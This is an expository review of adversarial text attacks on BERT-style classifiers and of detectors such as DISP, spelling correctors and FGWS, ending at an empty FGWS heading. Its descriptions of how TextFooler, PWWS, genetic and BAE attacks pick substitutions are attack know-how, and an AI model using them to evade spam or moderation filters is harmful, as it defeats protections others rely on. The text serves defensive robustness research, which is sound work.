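# Trained perturbation discriminators for detecting adversarial text, compared with simpler detectors

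## What is an adversarial text, and what must a detector do?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed number of classes. It may sort e-mail into spam and legitimate mail, news reports into topics, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Neural classifiers do this well on ordinary text, but small changes of wording can make them commit errors that no human reader would make. An adversarial text is one that somebody has altered to cause such an error.

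Research on the problem began with images, where an attacker can shift many pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that two different sequences of words are never entirely indistinguishable. A text attacker therefore has to make visible changes to letters or words, and a detector uses the traces those changes leave.

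### The definition

Let F be the victim classifier, the one that the attacker tries to fool, and let F(X) be the label that it gives to a text X. An altered version X_a of a clean text X is an adversarial text if three conditions hold:

- F(X) is the correct label for X;
- F(X_a) differs from F(X);
- a human reader would still give X_a the label of X.

The first two conditions are easy to check by running the classifier, but the third is harder, and researchers handle it differently. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) give only F(X) ≠ F(X_a) as a formula and ask in words that the changes be inconspicuous. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) add a formal requirement, Sim(X, X_a) ≥ ε, where Sim is an automatic score of how similar the two texts are and ε is a minimum that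 the attacker sets. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) allow any number of such constraints, which vary from one attack to the next.

Automatic scores are a weak substitute for human judgment, and even human checks can disagree depending on the question asked. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed 100 of their altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the sentiment of the original. Morris and colleagues generated texts with the same attack and asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.70, well below the minimum of 4 they propose. These results can both be true because a clumsy paraphrase of a bad review still reads as a bad review. But some alterations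 fail both tests. In one example collected by Morris and colleagues, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that changes its label in response has made no obvious mistake. Experiments still tend to count such texts as adversarial because they passed the attack software's checks.

### Altered letters and altered words

Attackers can work on characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture, to follow the division in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026). Most work on detection concerns characters and words. A short film review shows the difference:

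| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | This film offers many delights and surprises. |
| Character-level alteration | This film offers many deli**hg**ts and surprises. |
| Word-level alteration | This **movie** offers **enough** delights and surprises. |

The clean review and its word-level alteration come from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), whose attack changed a classifier's prediction for this review from positive to negative. The character-level version is an illustration of swapping two adjacent letters, which Zhou and colleagues use in their character-level attacks along with insertion and deletion.

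A spelling dictionary catches "delihgts" but not "movie" or "enough", which are correctly spelled English words. Some letter changes also pass a spelling check because they produce real words. In examples from Zhou and colleagues, swapping two letters turns "at its best" into "at its bets", and inserting one turns it into "at its beast".

### The classifiers under attack

Much of the research on detection uses BERT or RoBERTa as the victim. BERT is a neural language model that first learns to guess hidden words in a large body of text, then learns a specific task from labelled examples. RoBERTa is a closely related model that was stronger than BERT on film reviews in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020). Some studies also attack older networks such as the LSTM, which processes a text word by word.

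All these models turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. From the embeddings, the model computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a class is the classifier's confidence in it, which both attackers and defenders use. In the usual test, the attacker doesn't know how the classifier works internally but can submit any number of texts and see the classifier's confidence for each.

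### The attacks

Seven word-level attacks recur in the literature on detection. The simplest, the random attack, picks words at random and replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words by meaning. The prioritised attack also picks words at random, but replaces each with the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the true label. Mozes and colleagues tested both attacks on a RoBERTa model that classified about 93% of clean IMDb film reviews correctly. The random attack reduced its accuracy to 87.3%, and the prioritised attack reduced it to 41.5%.

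*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which also chooses which words to replace. It finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for every word, then ranks these replacements by how much damage each does and how much the original word matters to the classifier's decision.

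The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered copies of the text. In each round, it scores the copies by how strongly the classifier predicts the wrong label, combines randomly chosen pairs, favouring high scorers, and replaces one more word in each resulting copy with a near neighbour in embedding space. Changing at most a fifth of the words in each review, it fooled an LSTM on 97% of the IMDb reviews tested.

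TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, uses a greedy search instead. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the classifier's confidence. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each word and discards any that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much. If one of the remaining substitutes flips the label, the attack uses it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word.

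Morris and colleagues found TextFooler's limits too loose and built a stricter version, usually called TF-adjusted. It uses the same search, but the embeddings of the original and replacement words must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (the maximum is 1), the altered sentence must have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and a grammar checker must find no new errors. On IMDb, judges' ratings for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. The stricter texts were also harder to spot. When judges were shown a mix of real and altered sentences from film reviews, they identified which were which correctly 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TF-adjusted, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that does well against TextFooler may therefore be relying on faults that a more careful attacker would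 avoid.

Finally, BAE masks an important word and uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, so the result tends to read naturally. Some variants also insert words. Garg and Ramakrishnan warn that a word can fit the context but change the meaning. For example, BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". They filter the suggestions by sentence similarity, with partial success. Across three datasets, annotators identified the intended sentiment in 90 to 96% of the original texts, 84 to 85% of the texts from BAE's replacement variant, and 79 to 83% of TextFooler's.

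### The datasets

Four public collections supply most of the texts. The lengths below are medians in words, from Yoo and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 16 |
| IMDb | full film reviews | positive, negative | 161 |
| AG News | news headlines with short descriptions | world, sports, business, science and technology | 44 |
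| Yelp | restaurant reviews | positive, negative | 152 |

The difference in length between SST-2 and IMDb reviews affects both the attacker and the detector. To fool BERT, Jin and colleagues had to change 6.1% of the words in IMDb reviews and 16.7% in another set of film reviews, which average about 20 words, like those in SST-2. At average lengths, that is about 13 words in a long review and three or four in a short one. The long review therefore contains more altered words, but they are scattered among far more unaltered ones.

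### Detecting, correcting, retraining

A defender can use a detector to flag altered text, which the system can then discard or pass to a person. Token-level detectors identify suspicious words, while sequence-level detectors classify only the text as a whole. A defender can also attempt correction, which means recovering the right label, usually by replacing the suspicious words and running the classifier again. Zhou and colleagues argue that deleting those words instead would leave broken sentences that degrade the classifier's performance.

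The third option, retraining, changes the classifier itself. In adversarial training, the defender adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data, hoping the classifier will resist similar ones later. Results have been mixed. Ren and colleagues report that training on PWWS texts made their models more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of their own adversarial reviews, and the resulting model classified nearly all of them correctly but resisted new attacks no better than before. Morris and colleagues also saw no significant gain from adding TextFooler's output. Retraining a large model also takes time and money, and it can lower accuracy on clean text. Much of the appeal of detection and correction is that they leave the classifier unchanged.

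Whether flagging alone is enough depends on what the labels are for. Yoo and colleagues describe a company that classifies reviews automatically to learn what its customers think. An altered review is evidence about the attacker rather than the customers, so even a correct label for it would distort the count, and the company does best to discard it. This works as long as nobody needs an answer for each text. A mail filter, however, must deliver or withhold every message, so it still has to decide what to do with the ones it flags.

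### How to score a detector

A detector can err by missing an adversarial text or by flagging a clean one, and the standard measures weigh these errors differently.

- The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that it flags wrongly.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial.
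- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR: 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR). It is high only if both are.

If a test set holds 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean texts, and a detector flags 800 of the adversarial texts and 100 of the clean ones, its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 10%. Its precision is 800 out of 900, or 88.9%, and its F1 is 84.2%. Unlike TPR and FPR, precision and F1 also depend on the mix of adversarial and clean texts in the test set. Token-level detection uses the same formulas but counts words instead of texts, so a token-level F1 is not comparable with a sequence-level F1.

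Most detectors produce a score rather than a plain yes or no, and their users choose the threshold above which a text counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more adversarial texts and raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the curve, sums up this trade-off: it is the area under the line that plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. Equivalently, it is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so that 50% is no better than a coin toss and 100% is perfect. Because an AUC covers thresholds that nobody would use in practice, many papers also give the TPR at a fixed FPR, often 10%. (Yoo and colleagues define TPR in a sentence that actually describes precision, but the figures they report fit the usual meaning.)

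Restored accuracy measures correction separately from detection. It is the share of adversarial texts that the victim classifier labels correctly after the defence replaces the suspect words.

We can use these measures to test whether a model trained to recognise altered text beats a rule that takes only a few lines of code. Zhou and colleagues built their detector, DISP, around a perturbation discriminator, a BERT model trained on clean and altered text to identify the altered words. Mozes and colleagues later proposed FGWS, which replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops sharply. They reported an F1 up to 13 points higher than that of DISP.

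## How does a trained perturbation discriminator work?

Zhou and colleagues presented DISP at a conference on language processing in Hong Kong in November 2019. The system stands between the incoming text and the victim classifier. First, a perturbation discriminator marks the tokens that look altered. For each marked token, an embedding estimator then works out from the neighbouring words roughly what ought to be there, and a search through a large table of word embeddings turns this estimate into an actual word. The classifier reads the repaired text instead of the one that came in. A defender who needs no repair can stop after the discriminator and reject, for instance, every text with at least one marked token. (Some later discriminators skip the tokens and give a single verdict on the whole text.)

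The review "Old-form moviemaking at its bets", in which the attacker has swapped the last two letters of "best", will serve as the example.

### Finding the altered tokens

The discriminator is a BERT model with one small layer added. BERT starts with a fixed embedding for each token and revises it in twelve layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens. The result for token i is a context vector T_i, a list of 768 numbers that depends on both the token and the rest of the text. "Bets" therefore gets different vectors in "she placed two bets" and "moviemaking at its bets", which gives the discriminator a chance to learn that something is wrong in the second phrase.

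The added layer computes two logits for each token, one for "unaltered" (c = 0) and one for "altered" (c = 1), and picks the larger:

r_i = argmax_c (w_c · T_i + b_c)

The model learns both w_c, a list of 768 weights, and b_c, a single number. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. DISP collects every token with r_i = 1 in a set R of suspected tokens.

This is ordinary logistic regression. If y_0 and y_1 are the two logits, the estimated probability of an alteration is

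p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(y_0 − y_1))

and picking the larger logit amounts to flagging every token for which p_i exceeds one half. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that "bets" receives a logit of 0.4 for "unaltered" and 2.1 for "altered". Then p_i is 0.85 and DISP flags the word. If "its" receives 3 and −2, its probability is below 0.01 and it stays as it is. A defender who minded false alarms more than missed alterations could demand a probability higher than one half, although DISP as published does not.

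### Replacing them

DISP fills each gap by estimating an embedding and looking for a word near it. Zhou and colleagues assume that any word close in meaning to the lost one will do, since the classifier only has to predict the right label. They argue against having a language model fill in the most likely word, because such a model needs large and varied training data, and a poor one can make the text so incoherent that the classifier does even worse.

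For each token in R, DISP takes a window of five tokens, made up of the suspect and two neighbours on each side, and puts a blank in the suspect's place. A second BERT model, separate from the discriminator, reads the window and produces a context vector for the blank. Multiplying this vector by a learned table of weights W, with 768 rows and 300 columns, gives the estimated embedding:

e_i = T_i W

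Each e_i has 300 numbers, as do the embeddings in fastText, a public collection covering about two million words. Comparing e_i with every entry would take time proportional to k × n, where k is the length of an embedding and n is the number of entries. DISP instead searches a hierarchical navigable small-world graph, which links each embedding to some of those near it and arranges the links in layers, from sparse at the top to dense at the bottom. The search starts at the top, repeatedly moves to the linked embedding closest to e_i, and drops down a layer when no link leads closer. Search time grows with k × log n, so doubling the vocabulary adds very little. Building the graph takes longer, but the defender does it only once. The search can occasionally miss the true nearest neighbour, which matters little if a near-synonym is good enough.

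In the example, the window around the suspect word is "at its ___ .", with only a full stop to the right because the review ends there. If e_i is closest to the embedding of "best", DISP replaces "bets" with "best", and the classifier reads the original review. The published example of this recovery uses a slightly different alteration, "at its bet", in which the attacker deleted a letter. The two windows are identical once the damaged word is blanked out, so the repair is the same as long as the discriminator flags "bets".

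However, the blank also hides letters that would have helped identify the original word. In another of the published examples, the attacked review reads "My reaction in a word: disapponitment." Any spelling corrector would restore "disappointment". DISP's only context was a colon, a full stop and the end of "in a word". It filled the gap with "that", and the classifier then labelled the negative review positive. DISP did better with "a very orignal artist", where it wrote "imaginative" and the label stayed correct.

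DISP also has difficulty when altered words are close together. It estimates all the missing embeddings from the altered text before replacing anything, so one damaged word can be part of the context for another. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", it replaced the altered words with "painfully", "silly" and "one", and the classifier then labelled the positive review negative.

### Training the two models

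The discriminator has to learn from texts in which every token carries a label, altered or unaltered. These are cheap to produce, since a program can alter clean reviews and keep a record of where it did so. Zhou and colleagues use five kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Old-form moviemaking at its best. |
| Inserted letter | Old-form moviemaking at its **beast**. |
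| Deleted letter | Old-form moviemaking at its **bet**. |
| Swapped letters | Old-form moviemaking at its **bets**. |
| Random word | Old-form moviemaking at its **aggrandize**. |
| Neighbouring word | Old-form moviemaking at its **way**. |

The random word can be any word, whereas the random attack described earlier picks a random synonym. The neighbouring word comes from the ten words nearest to the original in embedding space. These are not always near-synonyms. For example, "way" can replace "best". Opposites also often have similar embeddings, because people use them in similar contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, calls this problem antonym intrusion. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) proposed adjusting the embeddings after training so that antonyms move apart. A neighbour swap in the DISP experiments may therefore change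 the meaning of a review, in which case the classifier is right to change its label.

The program draws a new sample of letter and word alterations for each pass through the training data. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the cross-entropy. For each token it equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the invented example, the discriminator gave a probability of 0.85 that "bets" is an alteration. The word is an alteration, so the loss is only 0.17. If "bets" had been the reviewer's own word, the loss would have been 1.87, and training would have changed the weights much more, in the opposite direction.

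The estimator is trained only on clean reviews, with no altered text. A window of five tokens slides along each review, the program blanks out the middle token, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the estimated embedding and the true embedding of the missing word. BERT's own training counts only the exact word as correct, whereas here a guess near the right embedding has a small loss. This fits the assumption that a near-synonym is enough. The drawback is that the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all the words that might fit. Both "best" and "worst" can follow "at its", and a point halfway between their embeddings is no closer to one than to the other. Replacing "funny" with "silly" in the example above may be a mild case of this.

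Neither loss involves the victim classifier. DISP does not change the classifier's weights, only its input, so the label is F(X_r) instead of F(X_a), where X_r is the repaired text. The defender can therefore use the same discriminator and estimator with several classifiers, or replace the classifier without changing them. At inference, DISP adds a pass through one BERT model for each text and a short pass through another for each flagged token.

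A few months before DISP, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a separately trained word recogniser in front of a classifier. Their recogniser handles only misspellings, while DISP also tries to catch substituted words. Zhou and colleagues were therefore only partly right to believe that DISP was the first defence against adversarial text that works without retraining.

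### How well does DISP find altered words?

The 2019 tests used a BERT classifier that correctly classified 92.3% of clean SST-2 sentences and 94.3% of clean IMDb reviews. For each test text and each kind of alteration, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered copies and kept one that changed the classifier's prediction. If none did, they kept the copy on which the classifier was least confident.

The detection test compared DISP only with an automatic spelling corrector, which serves as a simple detector if one treats every word it changes as flagged. The table gives the token-level F1 of each, in per cent.

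| Alteration | Corrector, SST-2 | DISP, SST-2 | Corrector, IMDb | DISP, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 65.9 | 92.8 | 8.2 | 65.2 |
| Deleted letter | 59.5 | 89.1 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| Swapped letters | 65.0 | 91.0 | 7.8 | 63.9 |
| Random word | 16.7 | 73.3 | 1.6 | 44.5 |
| Neighbouring word | 15.5 | 51.5 | 1.2 | 20.4 |
| Average | 44.5 | 79.5 | 5.2 | 51.1 |

DISP scores highest in every row. Its average somewhat overstates how well it detects word-level attacks, because three of the five rows cover attacks that change letters. For the two kinds of word substitution, its mean F1 is 62.4% on SST-2 and 32.5% on IMDb.

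The corrector's low scores come mostly from false alarms. It found more of the inserted letters than DISP did (93.7% against 88.7% on SST-2, and 93.7% against 50.7% on IMDb), but it also changed many words that nobody had tampered with. Its precision and recall imply about 0.9 false alarms per altered word on SST-2 and about 21 on IMDb, where long reviews presumably contain many names, slang words and ordinary typos. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in a system that discards every flagged text, but they may do little harm in one that only needs to label the text correctly, since a misspelled actor's name may not affect the label much.

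DISP's false alarms vary with the kind of alteration, which is odd because the untouched words are the same each time. On SST-2, its rate rises from 0.03 false alarms per altered word with inserted letters to 0.59 with neighbouring words, while the corrector's rate stays between 0.90 and 0.93 for all five kinds. A substituted word may make the words around it look suspicious too, so that the discriminator detects an alteration but flags the wrong token. Using a separate discriminator for each kind of alteration would produce a similar pattern, although the paper describes only one, trained on all of them. Whether there is one discriminator or several matters to a defender, who doesn't know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

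Neighbour swaps are the hardest alterations to detect in both datasets. Zhou and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen word usually lies much further from the original in embedding space, so it stands out more. On IMDb, DISP found about a fifth of the neighbour swaps, and only about a fifth of the words it flagged had been altered. DISP did poorly here on the alterations most like the attacks described earlier, since most of those attacks also look for substitutes with a similar meaning.

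The drop from SST-2 to IMDb also appears with inserted letters. DISP caught 88.7% of them in SST-2's short sentences but only 50.7% in IMDb's long reviews, with high precision on both. The length of the reviews is a more likely cause than the training data, because the discriminator has to find an altered word among hundreds of others. A version of DISP trained on IMDb protects SST-2 sentences almost as well as one trained on SST-2, so the training data is probably not the cause.

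### Does the repair restore the right label?

A detector can miss some alterations and still protect the classifier if the ones it misses do no damage. The next table therefore shows the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 after each defence, in per cent. The other defences are the corrector and two forms of retraining. Data augmentation adds a fixed set of altered texts to the training data, while adversarial training uses new ones in each pass.

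| Defence | No attack | Inserted letter | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Random word | Neighbouring word | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 78.2 |
| Data augmentation | 91.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial training | 91.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
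| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Corrector, then DISP | 92.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 85.0 |

Despite its false alarms, the corrector beats DISP by 8 points on inserted letters and by more than 5 on swapped letters. DISP is slightly ahead on deleted letters and far ahead on substituted words. Running the corrector first and then DISP on its output gives the best result in every attack column. This makes sense because the corrector uses the letters of the damaged word, while DISP's estimator uses everything except those letters. In a further experiment with more alterations per text, the undefended classifier got steadily worse, but the combination performed best throughout.

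Zhou and colleagues report that DISP improves on the best single competing method by a relative 2.51% on SST-2 and 5.10% on IMDb. In percentage points, DISP leads data augmentation by 2.0 on SST-2 and adversarial training by 4.5 on IMDb.

The smaller lead is also uncertain. The paper lists 1,821 test sentences for SST-2, but its accuracies fit a sample of 871 or 872. For example, 92.32% is 805 out of 872. This matches the size that Mozes and colleagues give for the dataset's validation set. With so few sentences, an accuracy of about 80% on any one attack has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The one-point lead over data augmentation on neighbour swaps could therefore easily be luck, though the lead of nearly four points on random words is less likely to be.

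On IMDb the figures run differently:

| Defence | No attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.9 | 87.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.9 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial training | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| DISP | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Corrector, then DISP | 94.0 | 90.9 |

DISP brings accuracy to within about a point of its level on clean reviews, and adding the corrector now lowers it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the corrector changing too many words. But the combination is less accurate than DISP alone only on reviews with deleted letters or random words, by about 5 points each. It matches DISP alone on clean reviews and on those with inserted or swapped letters, whereas a corrector that changes too many words should lower accuracy in all these cases.

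On IMDb, DISP found only 20.6% of the neighbour swaps, but accuracy on the attacked reviews rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, recovering nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the attack. On SST-2, it found more than half of the neighbour swaps but recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The few swaps that mislead the classifier may also be the easiest to detect. Alternatively, an attack found by trying random changes may only just move a text across the boundary between two labels, so almost any further change, including the replacement of a wrongly flagged word, could move it back. In that case, the discriminator contributes less to the recovery, and replacing words at random might work nearly as well. The 2019 tests did not include random replacement as a control, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

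The accuracies also include altered texts that never fooled the classifier. With no defence, the classifier still correctly labelled 85.7% of the altered IMDb reviews and 63.5% of the altered SST-2 sentences. A defence gets credit for these texts as long as it doesn't cause the classifier to mislabel them, so the scores are higher than they would be on only the texts that fooled the classifier.

### Missed words and wrong replacements

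DISP can fail because the discriminator misses an altered word or because the estimator picks a bad replacement. To separate these causes, Zhou and colleagues kept the discriminator but replaced every word it flagged with the original. This also made false alarms harmless, since an unaltered word was replaced with itself. Average accuracy on SST-2 rose from 80.8% to 84.3%.

A better estimator could therefore add at most 3.5 points. The remaining 8 points between 84.3% and the clean accuracy of 92.3% come from alterations that the discriminator missed. The imbalance is greatest for neighbour swaps, where perfect replacements would raise accuracy by 1.4 points and leave it 13 points below clean accuracy. With inserted letters, wrong replacements and missed alterations each lower accuracy by about 5 points. Even for these insertions, perfect replacements would take DISP only to 87.7%, below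 the spelling corrector's 90.8%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the estimator on its own. Its root-mean-square error was 0.044 on SST-2 and 0.103 on IMDb, which they consider small enough. That is hard to judge without knowing how far apart the embeddings of different words typically are. The experiment with the true words is more informative because it measures the effect on the label.

### How good is a spelling corrector, then?

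A plain spelling corrector does well against attacks that alter letters, so a trained discriminator may not be needed for them. Spelling correctors were already a common defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, lists several defences built on spelling checks, some of which use the context to choose the correction.

Pruthi and colleagues tested correctors against a stronger attacker, which tried every allowed edit until one changed the prediction. It could insert, delete or swap letters inside a word, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A single edit reduced a BERT model's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector they could find, raised it to 67.0%. With adversarial training instead, accuracy was only 47.0%.

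For inserted letters alone, After the Deadline brought accuracy to 77.0%, while the corrector in the DISP tests reached 90.8%. The two experiments used different correctors and differently trained classifiers, so the comparison is loose. Still, some of the difference is probably because the attacker in the DISP tests had only 50 random tries.

Pruthi and colleagues' own word recogniser did better than After the Deadline, with 75.0% accuracy under attack. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so swapping two inner letters does not change the representation. An LSTM then processes these representations in sequence and predicts the intended words. When the recogniser does not recognise a word, it outputs the neutral word "a". They also tried passing unrecognised words to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary. This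 reduced the errors from 10.6 to 6.9 per 100 words, but accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0%.

Their explanation is that an attacker benefits from every distinct output that a misspelling can produce. A recogniser that guesses at unfamiliar words gives the attacker many possible outputs, while one that always replaces them with "a" gives very few. DISP's blank works in a similar way, because once the discriminator flags a word, the estimator doesn't receive its letters and the particular misspelling makes no difference. The attacker's best hope is a misspelling that the discriminator doesn't flag.

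Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) report in *BERT-Defense* that a standard spellchecker and the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues both do poorly when the attacker uses lookalike characters, spells words by sound or removes the spaces between them. Their method combines the letters of each word with BERT's predictions from the context, needs no training on attacks, and performs about as well as human crowd-workers. This agrees with the SST-2 results, where the corrector and DISP together did better than either alone.

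All these figures are for BERT and older networks. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews work in which GPT-4 was nearly as robust to misspellings as human readers, so a defence against altered letters may help a newer, larger classifier less.

### Other text and another task

A defender may not have the data on which the victim classifier was trained. To simulate this, Zhou and colleagues trained both parts of DISP on IMDb reviews and used them to protect the SST-2 classifier. Average accuracy under attack was 80.1%, compared with 80.8% for the version trained on SST-2. The largest loss, 1.5 points, was on random words. The result is encouraging and shows that DISP can be trained on long reviews and used on short sentences. But the five kinds of alteration were the same, and both datasets consist of film reviews, so the experiment does not show whether DISP would work on news or e-mail.

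Another experiment used a different task, deciding whether a sentence is acceptable English, with data from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). BERT classified 85.2% of the clean sentences correctly but only 12.1% after one alteration, averaged over the five kinds. DISP raised this to 55.0%, with the best result on swapped letters (60.1%) and the worst on random words (48.5%).

Despite the 43-point improvement, a program that labeled every sentence "acceptable" would score higher, because it would be right about 70% of the time. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced the corpus, reports that 71.3% of the sentences from its main sources and 69.2% of those from a separate set of sources are acceptable. *QFrCoLA* (2025) gives 69.3% for the main development set.

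There is also some doubt about what the test measures. A human reader would not call "moviemaking at its aggrandize" acceptable English either, so a classifier that rejects such a sentence is correct, but the test counts its answer as an error. Zhou and colleagues note that alterations easily affect acceptability, and use this to explain why BERT is so vulnerable on CoLA. One could equally conclude that most of the altered sentences need a new label. DISP does often repair a broken sentence well enough for the classifier to accept it again, but this gain is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial text.

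### The attacks in the tests

Every attack in the 2019 tests used one of the five kinds of alteration on which the discriminator was trained, although the individual changes were new. Under these conditions, a discriminator might do well by learning patterns specific to a particular program, such as a tendency to insert words that nobody would write in a film review. The transfer experiment does not rule this out, because it uses the same program on different reviews.

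The attacks were also weak. They picked the most harmful of 50 random copies, whereas PWWS, TextFooler and the genetic attack rank words by importance or build on earlier successes. With neighbour swaps, this method lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDb by about 8 points, while TextFooler fools BERT on most IMDb reviews, although it may change many words in each. A DISP trained on random substitutions also has no training on the carefully chosen synonyms that such an attack tends to use. Mozes and colleagues later tested DISP against PWWS and the genetic attack and compared it with FGWS, which handles only word-level attacks.

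## How do the simpler detectors work?

FGWS relies on the fact that word-level attacks usually replace words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the victim classifier's training data and took the natural logarithm of the count. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDb, the replaced words had a mean log frequency of 6.9 (equivalent to about 1,000 occurrences), and their substitutes had a mean of 4.4 (about 80). On SST-2, the means were 4.8 (about 120) and 2.9 (about 18).

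### Common words out, rare words in

Mozes and colleagues compare the gap across attacks using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. For PWWS on IMDb, the standard deviations are 2.3 and 2.5, so d is about 2.5 / 2.4, or 1.0. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. If the log frequencies followed bell curves, a d of 1.0 would mean that a randomly chosen replaced word is more common than a randomly chosen substitute about 76% of the time.

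| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | d | d without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
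| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last column leaves out substitutes that never occur in the training data. This changes d little on IMDb but lowers it on SST-2 from 0.9–1.4 to 0.4–0.6, so much of the gap on SST-2 comes from these unknown words. If they enter the averages as zeros, the means imply that they made up roughly a quarter of PWWS's substitutes on SST-2 and about an eighth on IMDb.

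The random attack has the largest gap, even though it doesn't try to find harmful words. Most words in any text are common, while a synonym drawn at random from a dictionary can be one that hardly anyone uses. (PWWS turned "good fun" into "undecomposed fun" in one review.) So a large part of the gap comes from the synonym lists, but some classifiers add to it. Against an LSTM on IMDb, the substitutes' mean log frequency fell from 3.5 to 2.8 when the prioritised attack chose the most harmful synonym instead of a random one, which suggests that rare words did more damage. Against RoBERTa, the mean rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.6.

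Other attacks also tend to lower word frequency. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks, including TextFooler, against BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which classifies a text from short runs of neighbouring words. Across IMDb and AG News, average word frequency fell in 91.3% of the adversarial texts and rose in 8.0%. The average frequency of pairs of neighbouring words fell slightly more often, in 93.5% of the texts. In one example, the attacker replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is more common in the training data, with 22 occurrences against 6, but "stunning by" never occurs there. Lu and colleagues also made random substitutions in clean IMDb reviews, and the CNN did worse when these lowered the frequency than when they raised it. They attribute this to classifiers learning little about sequences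 that are rare in the training data.

However, the 91.3% figure comes from comparing each adversarial text with its original, which a detector never has, so it is not a detection rate. Clean reviews also contain plenty of rare words.

People also rely on rare words much less than attack programs do. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed 170 IMDb reviews altered by crowdworkers, who chose substitutes from their own vocabulary. Cohen's d was 0.2 for the crowdworkers, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for four automated attacks. The genetic attack's 0.5 was well below the 1.3 in the table above, which may be partly because the 2022 analysis kept only texts whose sentiment human judges considered unchanged. If so, the tendency to use rare words is weaker in the texts that best fit the definition of an adversarial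 text.

### The FGWS algorithm

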